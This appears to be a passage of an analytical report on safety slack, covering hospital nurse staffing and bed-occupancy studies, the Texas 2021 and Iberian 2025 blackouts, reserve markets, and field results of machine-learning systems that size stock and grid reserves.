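Researchers can control for many differences between hospitals by comparing a ward's thinly staffed days with its better-staffed ones, because the ward's building, specialty and usual mix of patients change little from one day to the next.

Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues (2018), in *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, studied 138,133 patients on 32 wards of one English hospital over three years. Each day in a patient's first five on which registered nurses worked fewer hours per patient than the ward's average was associated with a 3 percent higher hazard of death, or death rate over time (confidence interval about 1 to 6 percent). Patients had an average of 1.9 such days.

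Griffiths and colleagues also checked whether patients were sicker when staffing was low, using diagnoses and the first set of vital signs after admission, and found no significant link. Adjusting for weekends barely changed the result, and influenza was no more common among patients who died after days with low staffing. But staff hours per patient fall when a ward fills up, so the estimate may include some of the effect of crowding.

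*Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* (Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) avoids part of this problem by comparing the hours nurses worked with the hours managers had planned at least eight weeks earlier. It covers 53 wards in three hospitals during 2017. An extra 12-hour shift by a registered nurse was associated with 9.6 percent lower odds that anyone on the ward would die that day, but the confidence interval was very wide, from 0.3 to 18 percent. At least one patient died on 6.2 percent of ward-days, so if the link is causal, about 180 extra shifts would prevent one ward-day with a death.

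Zaranko and colleagues found no significant effect for total staffing, support workers or agency nurses. Agency staff worked only 7 percent of planned hours, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result gives little support for relying on agency nurses to cover peaks in demand. Harm from missing registered nurses was statistically clear only when a team was short by more than one, which suggests that a team can absorb a single absence.

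Studies that follow the same wards may "normalize chronically low staffing" if they treat each ward's usual staffing as adequate (*Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*). If managers cut a roster permanently, the ward's average falls too, and days at the new level no longer count as understaffed. These studies can therefore measure the harm from days when staffing is unusually low, but they may miss the harm from permanent understaffing.

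### A threshold for bed occupancy

Hospital planners usually aim for average bed occupancy of 85 to 90 percent. In *Stress on the Ward*, Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013) looked for the point at which a busy department becomes dangerous. They followed 82,280 patients in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals for up to seven days after admission. All had one of six high-risk conditions, such as stroke, pneumonia or a heart attack.

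Kuntz and colleagues tracked the highest occupancy each patient had experienced up to each day of their stay. This peak made no measurable difference to deaths until it passed 92.5 percent, above which deaths rose steeply. The confidence interval for this threshold runs from 88.9 to 96.0 percent.

Occupancy above the threshold accounted for an estimated 78 of the 4,247 deaths in the sample, or one in 55. Only 17 percent of patients experienced such crowding, and among them it accounted for an estimated one death in seven. A manager who looked at average death rates could easily miss this harm because it falls on a minority of patients.

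Kuntz and colleagues explain the threshold by the order in which a hospital uses up its buffers. Managers fill the spare beds, arrange overtime, bring in temporary staff and cancel planned operations, while doctors and nurses work harder and give priority to the sickest. High-risk patients stay fairly safe as long as any of these measures is still available. Once they are all used up, staff have to cut corners even with seriously ill patients, and stress leads them to make more mistakes. In queueing theory, waiting times rise steeply but smoothly, so the theory alone does not explain why deaths turn sharply upward at a threshold.

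A full department may also send its healthiest patients home early. Those who remain would then be sicker on average, and the death rate would rise even if care were unchanged. Kuntz and colleagues tested for this with two models. The main one keeps discharged patients in the data and assumes they survived the week. The other estimates discharge and death together, and gives a threshold of 92.4 percent. The researchers also controlled for the month and the day of the week, but a bad week of influenza within a month could still both fill the beds and bring in sicker patients.

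Kuntz and colleagues measured occupancy against the largest number of patients each department had held at midnight during the study, because official bed counts often differ from the number of beds in use. A department that never filled its beds would still have reached 100 percent by this measure. Managers therefore cannot apply the 92.5 percent figure to their official bed count as a safe limit.

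Other occupancy studies have had mixed results. KC and Terwiesch (2009) found that sustained overwork raised mortality among heart and chest patients at a US hospital, but found no significant effect of bed occupancy. Schilling and colleagues (2010) studied 166,920 emergency patients in 39 Michigan hospitals and found higher mortality among those who arrived when their hospital was in the busiest third of its range. Kuntz and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed the threshold, or misjudged the effect on either side of it, because they did not test for one. That could explain KC and Terwiesch's null result, but occupancy may also have had no effect at the hospital they studied.

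The threshold may also differ between hospitals. Medical Xpress' *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality, finds analysis* (2023) describes a University of Basel study of 102 Swiss general hospitals, in which small hospitals reached their capacity limit much earlier than large ones. This fits the fact that a few extra patients take up a larger share of a small hospital's beds.

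### Flexible capacity and what it costs

An occupancy threshold strengthens the case for flexible capacity, because a hospital needs the extra staff only on its fullest days. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that adding 1 percent to the capacity of every department in their sample would save 22 lives a year and cost €30.4 million. Keeping the extra beds ready all year but staffing them only above the threshold would save as many lives for 43 percent less.

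This estimate assumes that the nurses will come when managers call. The English records suggest that they often won't, and a hospital can't make up for missing nurses with spare beds. Paying nurses to be on call would make the arrangement more reliable but use up some of the saving.

The German estimate is about €1.4 million per life, more than a hundred times the net cost in the English simulation. The two are hard to compare because Kuntz and colleagues count the cost of extra capacity for whole departments but only the deaths of patients with six conditions. They also do not subtract savings from shorter stays. The gap is so large that neither figure is a safe basis for a budget.

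Hospitals can also pool beds with their neighbours. Kuntz and colleagues estimate that this would have prevented 34 percent of the deaths they attribute to high occupancy, without adding any beds. But pooling works only while at least one of the hospitals has room.

### "Going solid"

*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes what can happen inside a hospital when no unit has room. The term comes from nuclear engineers. A steam boiler is manageable while it contains both water and steam, because the steam can compress and absorb changes in pressure. When water fills it completely, the boiler has "gone solid" and suddenly becomes hard to control.

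Empty beds help a hospital absorb delays. If only intensive care is full, nurses can keep a patient in the recovery room for a few hours with little effect on the rest of the hospital. When every unit is full, a small delay in one can stop work in another.

In the paper's main example, a nurse near the end of an operation on patient A called the recovery room and learned that it was full. Patient B was there because intensive care had no free bed. Patient C was well enough to leave intensive care but had no ward bed. Patient D, who was in the bed patient C needed, was ready to go home but was still waiting for a relative to collect him, and this delay kept the operating room occupied. The hospital stayed in this condition for about five weeks, and senior managers began making decisions about individual beds and operations themselves.

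Staff in a solid hospital also start to hide resources. A nurse may report that an empty bed is still being cleaned, or a doctor may keep a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the bed for someone coming from surgery. Each choice protects one unit's patients but helps keep the rest of the hospital full. This hidden slack makes the shortage worse, unlike Friedberg's unofficial factory stockpiles, which kept production going.

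Cook and Rasmussen blame the loss of buffers on modern management techniques and information systems, which helped hospitals remove inefficiencies. This was an early version of the claim that software causes organizations to lose slack. They support it with cases and a conceptual model, but do not measure how much slack hospitals had lost or separate the effects of software and management. They note that running full can be profitable because the hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients, so managers had a reason to fill their beds with or without better software.

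### Queensland's minimum ratios

California was the first US state to set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios by law, effective in 2004. According to *Citation Network Analysis of Nurse Staffing Research from the Past Two Decades*, the state now requires at least one nurse for every five patients on medical and surgical wards. The Australian state of Queensland has come closest to a trial of such a policy. In July 2016 it set minimum ratios for 27 public hospitals, averaging one nurse to four patients by day and one to seven at night on acute medical and surgical wards.

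*Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others in the state that had similar patients but no ratios. It used records for 231,902 patients before the law and 257,253 two years after it.

| Change after the law | Hospitals with ratios | Comparison hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of death within 30 days | 11% lower (5 to 16% lower) | 7% higher (3% lower to 17% higher) |
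| Odds of readmission within 7 days | No change (5% lower to 4% higher) | 6% higher (1 to 12% higher) |

Lengths of stay fell in both groups, but by 5 percent more in the hospitals with ratios. McHugh and colleagues estimate that the savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions were more than twice the cost of the extra nurses. In their slides on the study, *RN4CAST Australia* (2021), Aiken, McHugh and colleagues also estimate that 145 deaths were avoided.

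The comparison hospitals help rule out changes that affected the whole state, but the government did not choose the 27 hospitals at random. There was also only one measurement before the law, so the two groups may already have been diverging. The staffing figures came from surveys that 32 percent of nurses answered before the law and 27 percent afterwards, and only 36 of the 55 hospitals had reliable figures.

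Improvements other than staffing may also have contributed to the difference in mortality. Relative to the comparison hospitals, the odds of death fell by about 17 percent, but McHugh and colleagues estimate that one fewer patient per nurse lowers the odds by 7 percent. At that rate, each nurse would need to have two or three fewer patients to explain the whole difference, although the margins of error are wide enough for a smaller change to explain it.

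### Objections to fixed ratios

Critics call staffing ratios inflexible and inefficient because they don't account for how much care each patient needs. At the English hospital that Griffiths and colleagues followed for three years, average registered-nurse time ranged from 2.9 hours per patient per day on a respiratory ward to 9.6 on a ward for seriously ill kidney patients. A single ratio for both would either overstaff the respiratory ward or leave the kidney ward dangerously short of nurses. Queensland limits this problem by applying its ratios to similar kinds of ward and keeping its older workload planning system alongside them.

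Hospitals may also be unable to hire the nurses a law requires. According to *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, about one registered-nurse post in ten is vacant in England. A hospital that cannot hire could meet a ratio by closing beds, but this would send patients to other hospitals and raise occupancy there. Some hospitals may ignore the law. South Korea requires two nurses for every five patients. *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality* calls this a low standard by international comparison, yet about a third of the hospitals in that study did not meet it.

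A ward can comply fully with a staffing ratio and still have no slack. A ward with 28 patients and seven nurses meets a ratio of one to four exactly, but falls below it as soon as a nurse goes home sick or another patient arrives. To meet the ratio reliably, the ward needs an eighth nurse, who will look surplus on an ordinary day. A planner who cuts staffing to the legal minimum to save money will roster seven and go back to hiring agency nurses when the ward is short.

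## Power grids: evidence from blackout investigations

Grid operators hold several kinds of slack, and written rules set the size of most of them. After a major blackout, officials publish an account of which kind ran out. The accounts of Texas in February 2021 and of Spain and Portugal in April 2025 both describe grids with nominal spare capacity that operators could not use when they needed it.

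### The margins a grid holds

Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second. If a large power plant fails, the grid's frequency drops below its normal 60 cycles per second in North America, or 50 in Europe. Generators that hold operating reserve then raise their output to restore it. If the reserve runs out, operators cut off some customers, a step called load shedding, to save the rest of the grid. If they act too late, more plants disconnect automatically to protect their machinery, and the shortage gets worse.

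Planning reserve, which covers years rather than minutes, is the amount by which expected capacity exceeds forecast peak demand. A region with a forecast peak of 100,000 megawatts (MW) and 115,000 MW of expected capacity has a margin of 15 percent. North American planners commonly aim for a margin that would leave them short of power about one day in ten years. In calculating it, they have traditionally assumed that plants break down independently.

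Operators must also run the grid so that it survives the loss of any single component. Suppose two power lines supply a town and each can carry 100 MW. The operator can send only 100 MW in total, because either line may have to carry all of it if the other fails. At least half of the lines' combined capacity therefore goes unused in normal operation.

*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains voltage control through reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and producing it raises the voltage. Power lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so a spare generator 500 kilometres away can replace lost energy but can do little for local voltage. A grid can therefore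 have ample operating reserve but no voltage margin in the region that needs it.

### Texas, February 2021

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the state's grid. In its outlook for the winter of 2020–21, ERCOT forecast peak demand of about 57,700 MW and more than 82,000 MW of available capacity, a margin of over 40 percent.

*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an investigation by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which sets North American reliability standards, describes what happened next. Forecasters predicted the cold, and ERCOT warned plant owners on 8 February. At 8 p.m. on 14 February, demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW. Plants were failing in growing numbers, and at 12:15 a.m. ERCOT declared an emergency because its operating reserve had fallen too low. It began load shedding at 1:20 a.m., but plants kept failing and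 the frequency kept dropping. The frequency fell so low that another 17,000 MW would have disconnected automatically if it had stayed there for nine minutes, which could have blacked out the whole grid. It recovered after more than four minutes.

ERCOT shed load for nearly three days, with a peak of 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the cost to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

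An average of 34,000 MW of capacity, about 40 percent of what ERCOT had expected to have, was unavailable for more than two days. Building more plants of the same kind would have been an expensive remedy. If 40 percent of the new plants had also been unavailable, Texas would have needed about 33,000 MW of them to supply the 20,000 MW of demand that ERCOT cut off.

The power system lacked a margin of protection against cold. Across Texas and the neighbouring states, freezing caused 44 percent of the plant outages, and fuel problems, mostly a shortage of natural gas, caused another 31 percent. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half as wells froze or lost power. Some of the load shedding meant to contain the power shortage made it worse by cutting electricity to gas facilities that supplied power plants.

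FERC and NERC had recommended winter preparations after earlier cold spells, but plant owners were free to ignore the advice and decide how well to protect their equipment. The design limits they reported were unreliable, since 81 percent of the freezing failures occurred at temperatures warmer than the plant's stated limit. Many gas plants also bought fuel or pipeline space on contracts that did not guarantee delivery.

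Texas paid plants for the electricity they sold and for a limited amount of operating reserve, but made no general payment for being available. Prices could rise to $9,000 per megawatt-hour during a shortage, and regulators expected that prospect to persuade owners to prepare. The incentive was too weak, perhaps because an owner whose plant froze lost only its own sales and contracts, while the public suffered the deaths and most of the economic damage.

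This looks like a case of efficiency pressure, and FERC and NERC treated cost as an obstacle when they recommended that owners have a chance to recover the cost of refitting their plants. But a comparison from the same storm weakens that argument. The neighbouring Southwest Power Pool (SPP) did require its utilities to hold planning reserve, but paying for capacity did not ensure that it was protected from the cold. In SPP, 15 percent of generating units had no winter plan, compared with 7 percent in ERCOT.

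Access to other regions' slack made a much clearer difference. SPP had an average of 20,000 MW unavailable for more than four days, but had to shed load for only a little over four hours in total. At the peak, its neighbour MISO imported nearly 13,000 MW from regions further east that had escaped the cold, and passed some of it on to SPP. ERCOT could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW, because Texas has long kept its grid largely separate to avoid federal regulation, a decision that had little to do with trimming idle capacity.

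### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout happened on a mild, sunny day with plenty of generation. Wind and solar plants supplied about 70 percent of Spain's output, and Spain was exporting electricity. A 49-member panel of European grid operators and regulators investigated for ten months. The timeline below combines *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, with *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the panel's 472-page report.

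| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage swing back and forth across the peninsula |
| 12:19–12:22 | Iberian generators swing against those in eastern Europe |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
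| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

Operators stopped the swings by reconnecting power lines and reducing exports. Both measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. When renewable plants then cut their output, they also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose further. High voltage made plants disconnect, and each disconnection raised the voltage again. Automatic load shedding, which is designed for a shortage of generation, made the overvoltage worse by removing equipment that was absorbing reactive power. Bialek notes, however, that blocking it would not have prevented the blackout.

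Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal 5,900 MW, which, according to Digital Substation, was all the electricity the two countries were using. More than 50 million people lost power. Portugal needed about 12 hours to restore its grid, and Spain about 16.

The panel's simulations show that more reactive power margin could have prevented the cascade. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that even "significantly higher inertia values" would not have kept the two countries synchronized with the rest of Europe. Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, and some commentators had blamed the blackout on a lack of it.

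Spain's grid rules left almost no margin between the highest voltage allowed in normal operation and the voltage at which power plants could disconnect. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt (kV) lines at or below 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV, and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. That left a margin of 0 to 5 kV, compared with 15 to 20 kV under the European limit. At some plants, protection equipment was also set to disconnect earlier than the rules allowed, so those plants went offline while the grid's voltage was still within its legal range.

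Much of the slack that Spain's grid needed existed but was unavailable. The grid has large coils, called shunt reactors, that absorb reactive power when connected. About 42 percent of their capacity was disconnected at 12:32, partly because operators had switched some of them off during the earlier swings. Reconnecting them required a manual decision, and the operators did not have enough time. Renewable plants could have adjusted their reactive power to the voltage, as they do in Portugal, but Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. Portugal had no voltage problem of its own until Spain's grid failed.

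### Who left voltage control short

Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, decides each day how many conventional plants must run to control voltage, according to its report *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). Ten were available for this on the day of the blackout, fewer than usual because of a fire at one plant. In a statement (2025), Red Eléctrica said it always assumes in its daily calculations that every plant meets its legal obligations. Several plants did not meet theirs. The rules required conventional plants to match their reactive power target at least 75 percent of the time, but there was no economic consequence if they fell short. Spain paid these plants for running when the operator called them, regardless of how well they controlled voltage.

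APD's *Blackout of 28-A* describes the dispute that followed the blackout. A government committee found that voltage control had been insufficient because Red Eléctrica had scheduled too little, the plants had not delivered it, or both. Red Eléctrica maintained that the blackout would not have happened if the plants had delivered the voltage control required of them. The power companies replied that Red Eléctrica had ordered too little capacity and distributed it badly. The European panel did not assign liability.

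The strongest hint that anyone left the grid short to save money is the way Spain's regulator, the CNMC, rewards the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (November 2026) reported that the CNMC had cut the operator's performance incentive for 2025 by 84 percent because its use of gas plants to stabilize the grid had surged and its forecasts had contained errors. Under this incentive, an operator loses money when it buys more slack, even in the year of a blackout. But the cut came long after the blackout, and nobody has shown that the incentive affected the schedule for 28 April.

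The CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) offers a milder explanation, suggesting that years of work on integrating Spain into the European electricity market may have drawn attention away from the physical operation of the grid. It also maintains that the necessary rules and tools existed at the time, though the CNMC has an interest in that conclusion because it wrote many of those rules. But Bialek similarly argues that Spain concentrated on adding renewable plants and paid less attention to adapting how it ran the grid.

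Outdated rules, badly set equipment and slow switching therefore explain more of the Iberian blackout than cost cutting does. Several remedies, such as using the controls renewable plants already have, would have cost little. This makes the blackout a poor example of an organization trading safety for efficiency, but it does illustrate a safety margin that nobody was responsible for measuring.

The penalties so far are small compared with the damage. *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (Qué!, 2026) reports that the first proposed fines are for minor breaches, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000. The regulator has also opened three cases over alleged very serious breaches, including one against Red Eléctrica's parent company (El Español, *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón*, 2026).

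### How far a blackout report can be trusted

Investigators can establish a mechanism with some confidence because they can rerun the event in a simulator and change one condition at a time. The European panel tested reactive power and inertia separately this way. However, WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that some plant owners had no fault recordings, so it could not find out why their plants disconnected. Many events also happened so close together that the panel could not determine their exact order.

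Like the court reports that Rasmussen used, these investigations cover only failures, so we cannot learn from them how often a thin margin leads to a blackout. If Spain's one blackout came from 500 days of equally weak voltage control, the daily risk would be one in 500, but if it came from five such days, the risk would be one in five. Those risks would justify very different spending. The panel recommends that grid operators examine every unexpected plant disconnection during normal operation, which would start to provide a count of the cases that did not end in a blackout.

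The 2021 Texas freeze was the fourth cold spell in ten years to endanger grids in the region, so planners had reason to treat severe freezes as a recurring hazard. They could estimate from that record how often dangerous cold occurs, but not how likely a particular reserve margin is to be too small.

### Data centers and shrinking reserves

AI affects these margins most directly through its demand for electricity. In its latest ten-year assessment, published in January 2026, NERC projected that summer peak demand in North America would rise by about 224,000 MW over the decade, up from 132,000 MW in the previous year's assessment. New data centers account for most of the increase. NERC found that 13 of the 23 areas it covers could run short of supply during the decade, some of them only in extreme conditions.

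In December 2025, PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, tried to buy enough capacity for the year starting in June 2027 and fell 6,623 MW short. That left an expected reserve margin of 14.8 percent, against a target of 20 percent. This resembles the blackout model in which growing demand uses up the safety margin, except that demand is now growing much faster than utilities can build plants and lines.

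Forecasts of data-center demand may prove too high, because developers often apply to several utilities for one project. Data centers could also provide slack by using less power for a few hours a year. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that US grids could take on about 76,000 MW of new demand with little new capacity if the new customers cut their yearly consumption by an average of 0.25 percent, with the cuts made when supply was tightest. The benefit depends on whether data centers reduce their use when a grid operator asks.

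Uncoordinated reductions in demand are dangerous because a sudden loss of demand raises voltage, much as the loss of reactive power absorption did in Spain. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused data centers to switch to their backup supplies, and about 1,500 MW of demand disappeared at once. Voltage rose, and operators had to disconnect equipment to bring it down, but there was no blackout.

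Data centers use up reserve no matter what software controls the grid. Using AI to operate the grid is a separate issue. Some machine-learning tools schedule plants or size reserves, and such a system could shrink or enlarge the margin depending on its objective. Neither investigation names AI as a cause of the blackout.

The Iberian case gives some support to replacing idle buffers with faster control. About half of France's shunt reactors, the coils used to lower grid voltage, can connect automatically when voltage rises quickly, and the European panel wants other operators to automate theirs. Automation could have connected the coils that Spain's operators had no time to connect. But faster decisions would not have shortened the time power plants need to start. Red Eléctrica called for more plants after the swings, and the quickest needed about 90 minutes to warm up, according to Insurance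 Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025).

### Paying for reserve

Since the blackout, Spain has scheduled more conventional plants to control voltage. Ara's *Red Eléctrica estimates the cost of reinforcing the electrical system* (2025) reported that this "reinforced" operation kept more than twenty gas plants ready. The operation cost €422 million from May to October 2025, or 2.34 percent of the electricity system's total costs, according to Red Eléctrica (2025). That is about €1.40 a month for each person in Spain.

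*Competencia no logra avanzar en el traslado del coste* (El Español, 2026) gives a much higher figure, €3,570 million, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Red Eléctrica also pays plants to change their schedules for many other reasons, such as overloaded lines, and the total cost of all these changes rose from €724 million in 2021 to €3,347 million in 2025. Red Eléctrica (2026) says reinforced operation was only a minor part of the 2025 total. Spain has had no second national blackout, but such events are too rare for this to show much about whether the extra plants were needed. The extra plants may become less necessary, because in October 2025 Red Eléctrica began authorizing renewable plants to control voltage.

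Regulators elsewhere require planning reserve to be bought in advance. Under a reserve obligation, each electricity retailer must contract for enough capacity to meet its customers' peak demand plus a margin. In a capacity market, the grid operator buys the required total at auction and passes on the cost. Plants earn money for being available, whether or not anyone needs their electricity, and may owe a penalty if they fail in an emergency.

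The price at PJM's December 2025 auction was about $333 per megawatt per day, so a plant credited with 500 MW would earn about $61 million a year. The total was $16.4 billion, or roughly $245 for each person PJM serves. Because every plant receives the same price, most of that money goes to plants that run on ordinary days. Each megawatt of real slack therefore costs much more than the auction price. The price reached its regulatory limit but still did not attract enough supply.

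PJM's record shows that a grid operator can pay for capacity and not get it. During a cold spell in January 2014, about 22 percent of its generating capacity was out of service. PJM then introduced higher payments for reliable plants and heavy penalties for failures. In the storm of December 2022, nearly a quarter of its capacity failed, most of it gas-fired. PJM charged the owners about $1.8 billion, which a settlement later reduced to about $1.2 billion. The penalties had not made the fleet noticeably more reliable, though PJM had enough plants in total to avoid cutting off customers. Utilities in Tennessee and the Carolinas, which plan their own reserves without a capacity market, had to cut power to some customers.

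After 2021, Texas instead required power plants to prepare for winter and had the state inspect them. In February 2025, ERCOT met a record winter demand of more than 80,000 MW without load shedding. The cold was milder than in 2021, and Texas had added many batteries and solar plants, so the inspections alone do not explain this result. Unlike capacity payments alone, though, they address the failure that investigators found.

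PJM has since begun crediting each type of plant according to how much power it expects that type to deliver when the grid is under the most strain. In the auction for 2025–26, the first to use this method, a 100-MW gas turbine without a second fuel counted as about 62 MW.

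## What AI systems in service have done to stocks, reserves and rosters

Large retailers and some grid operators now use machine learning to decide how large a buffer of stock or reserve power to hold, and a few have published the results. Alibaba's system cut stock, while Amazon's cut it in one trial and raised it in two others. In Belgium, a legal minimum usually prevents the software from lowering the reserve held against a shortage. The published results mostly cover ordinary months, so they show much more about the size of buffers than about what happens in a crisis.

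### Stock at Alibaba and Amazon

Since October 2025, a reinforcement learning system has set the reorder quantity for every product that Alibaba owns and sells on Tmall, its online shopping site. It covers more than 100,000 products in about 20 warehouses. The system replaced a mix of older learned policies and the more usual method, in which a forecast feeds a planning program. Alibaba trains it to lower both the share of days that end with a product out of stock and the average time that stock sits in a warehouse. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports three comparisons.

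| Period and products | Compared with | Time in stock | Out-of-stock rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, a tenth of imported products | Other imported products | 9.5 days less | Fell by 0.83% |
| April 2025, all imported products | Simulation of the old methods | 1 day less | No clear difference |
| April 2025, 87% of domestic products | Simulation of the old methods | 2 days less | No clear difference |
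| July–August 2025, imported products | Same months of 2024 | 20% less | Not noticeably worse |

The April figures are the most useful. Alibaba chose products with stock problems for the 2024 pilot, and some of them would probably have improved anyway. The comparison between summers does not control for other changes. In April, the system cut stocks of the domestic bestsellers by four days and stocks of the slowest sellers by less than one day.

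Alibaba estimates that it now holds about 350 million yuan less stock, out of roughly 5 billion, and saves 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. If a supply disruption made the company run out, and it would have earned a 20 percent profit on the missing stock, it would lose 70 million yuan, or about five years of savings. The cut therefore pays if such disruptions happen less than about once every five years. That seems a reasonable risk for household goods, but the result would be different for a medicine.

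Several features of the system could leave it short of stock in a crisis. Its out-of-stock measure counts a day with one disappointed customer the same as a day with a thousand. Alibaba aims to retrain it about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, so it can adapt once a disruption has begun but may never have trained on one before. In training, deliveries always take the expected time. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained this way may hold too little stock if delivery times vary a lot, although theirs coped with the variation that occurred in service. They report no results from a port closure or a factory fire.

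Amazon's evidence is stronger because it comes from randomized trials. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) describes three trials at an unnamed "large e-retailer". The first, which *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) also covers, used a method that Xie and colleagues attribute to Amazon. The trials lasted several months and covered thousands of products. The company randomly assigned each product to either a learned policy or its existing system, which orders enough to bring stock up to a target.

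| Trial | Stock | Order quantity | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2% lower | 31.1% higher | No clear change |
| 2 | 11.1% higher | 7.2% lower | 3.4% higher |
| 3 | 3.3% higher | No clear change | 1.8% higher |

The policy in the first trial learned in a simulator where orders could arrive late but always arrived in full. For the other two trials, the researchers built a simulator from real delivery records, in which suppliers sometimes sent only part of an order or nothing. The policy that learned from these shortfalls held more stock than the existing system. In tests on past data, it also placed larger orders than the earlier policy for products whose suppliers often fell short.

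This is the best field evidence that an optimizer can add slack when its training includes the failures that slack protects against. It isn't conclusive, because the company did not run the two learned policies against each other, and the trials may have differed in other ways. The tests on past data also ended on 1 February 2020, just before the pandemic disrupted supply chains. The researchers tracked stock, orders, sales and a financial score in the trials, but did not report how either policy performed in a serious disruption.

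### Reserves in Belgium and Britain

Elia, which runs Belgium's high-voltage grid, used to set its upward reserve, the capacity that covers a power shortage, once a year. Since 2020 it has set the figure each morning for every four-hour block of the next day. Its software searches two years of records for periods with similar forecasts of wind, sun, demand and temperature, and measures the gap between supply and demand in those periods. It then adds the risk of plant failures and calculates the reserve that would cover 99 percent of the possible shortfalls.

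In *Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves*, De Vos, Stevens and colleagues tested two versions of this method in a simulation of 2020. Average upward reserve fell from a constant 1,417 MW to 1,365 MW with one version and 1,353 MW with the other. It rose to about 1,460 MW in riskier periods and dropped to 1,304 or 1,271 MW in quieter ones. The method mainly moved slack to the hours when it seemed necessary, and cut the average reserve by about 4 percent.

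In risky periods, one version of the method cut the risk of a shortfall only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.11 percent, and the other left it unchanged. Over the whole year, the time when reserve would not have covered the imbalance rose from about 6 hours to 9 or 10. This was still close to the 99.9 percent target, which allows about 9 hours, so the method mostly removed protection beyond the target. De Vos and colleagues estimated savings of €2.5 million to €3 million a year, against running and development costs of about €1 million.

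Elia has since adopted rules that aim to cover 99.0 percent of imbalances, the minimum under European law. On its own, that target would allow about 88 hours of shortfall a year. People chose the target, and it could have removed far more slack than the algorithm did. But the law also requires upward reserve to at least match the largest single failure, such as the loss of a 1,039 MW plant, and to cover 99 percent of past imbalances. According to Elia (2023), the machine-learned figure for upward reserve is typically below one of these legal floors, so the floor determines how much is held. The software has more influence over downward reserve, which absorbs surplus power.

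The floors matter because the learned part of the calculation leaves out most extreme events. Elia removes large plant failures and exceptional market events from the records, reasoning that two years is too short to represent them. It adds plant failures back separately but assumes that each plant fails independently, which the Texas freeze of 2021 showed can be badly wrong. Elia also leaves out storms that shut down offshore wind farms, because forecasters can usually predict them and it has other measures to deal with them.

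Elia also holds a smaller reserve that responds automatically within minutes. This reserve used to be fixed at 117 MW. Elia projected that sizing it with a new machine-learning method would raise it to an average of 170 MW in 2024. It then added a rule that adjusts the reserve to the grid's recent performance. The rule shrinks the reserve by up to 36 percent if supply and demand have been in closer balance than the law requires, and enlarges it by up to 44 percent if the balance has been worse. With this rule, the projected average fell to 119 MW.

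This rule is a formula for the trimming after a calm spell that Moran and colleagues described. Elia introduced it after discussions with the Belgian regulator and planned to start using it in October 2024. Its limits keep the reserve from falling toward zero, and Elia expects the reductions to fade as European standards tighten. In Elia's *Consultation Report*, the industry group BOP objects that Belgium was already buying only about half the automatic reserve that a common European benchmark implied. Elia replied that its control of the grid was acceptable and about average for Europe.

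Elia is also studying whether it can rely on capacity that nobody has contracted to provide. Its *Public consultation* describes a machine-learning forecast of the voluntary offers that plants will make the next day. If the forecast is good, Elia can pay for less guaranteed reserve. But the offers could disappear on a day when every plant is short.

Elia must report to its regulator within 15 working days when it uses certain emergency measures to balance the grid, so at least some failures are publicly recorded. No published comparison appears to link these failures to the change in how Elia calculates reserves. In its outlook for summer 2026, Elia expects to rely on last-resort measures on some sunny weekends, but attributes this to surplus solar power, not to its reserve calculations.

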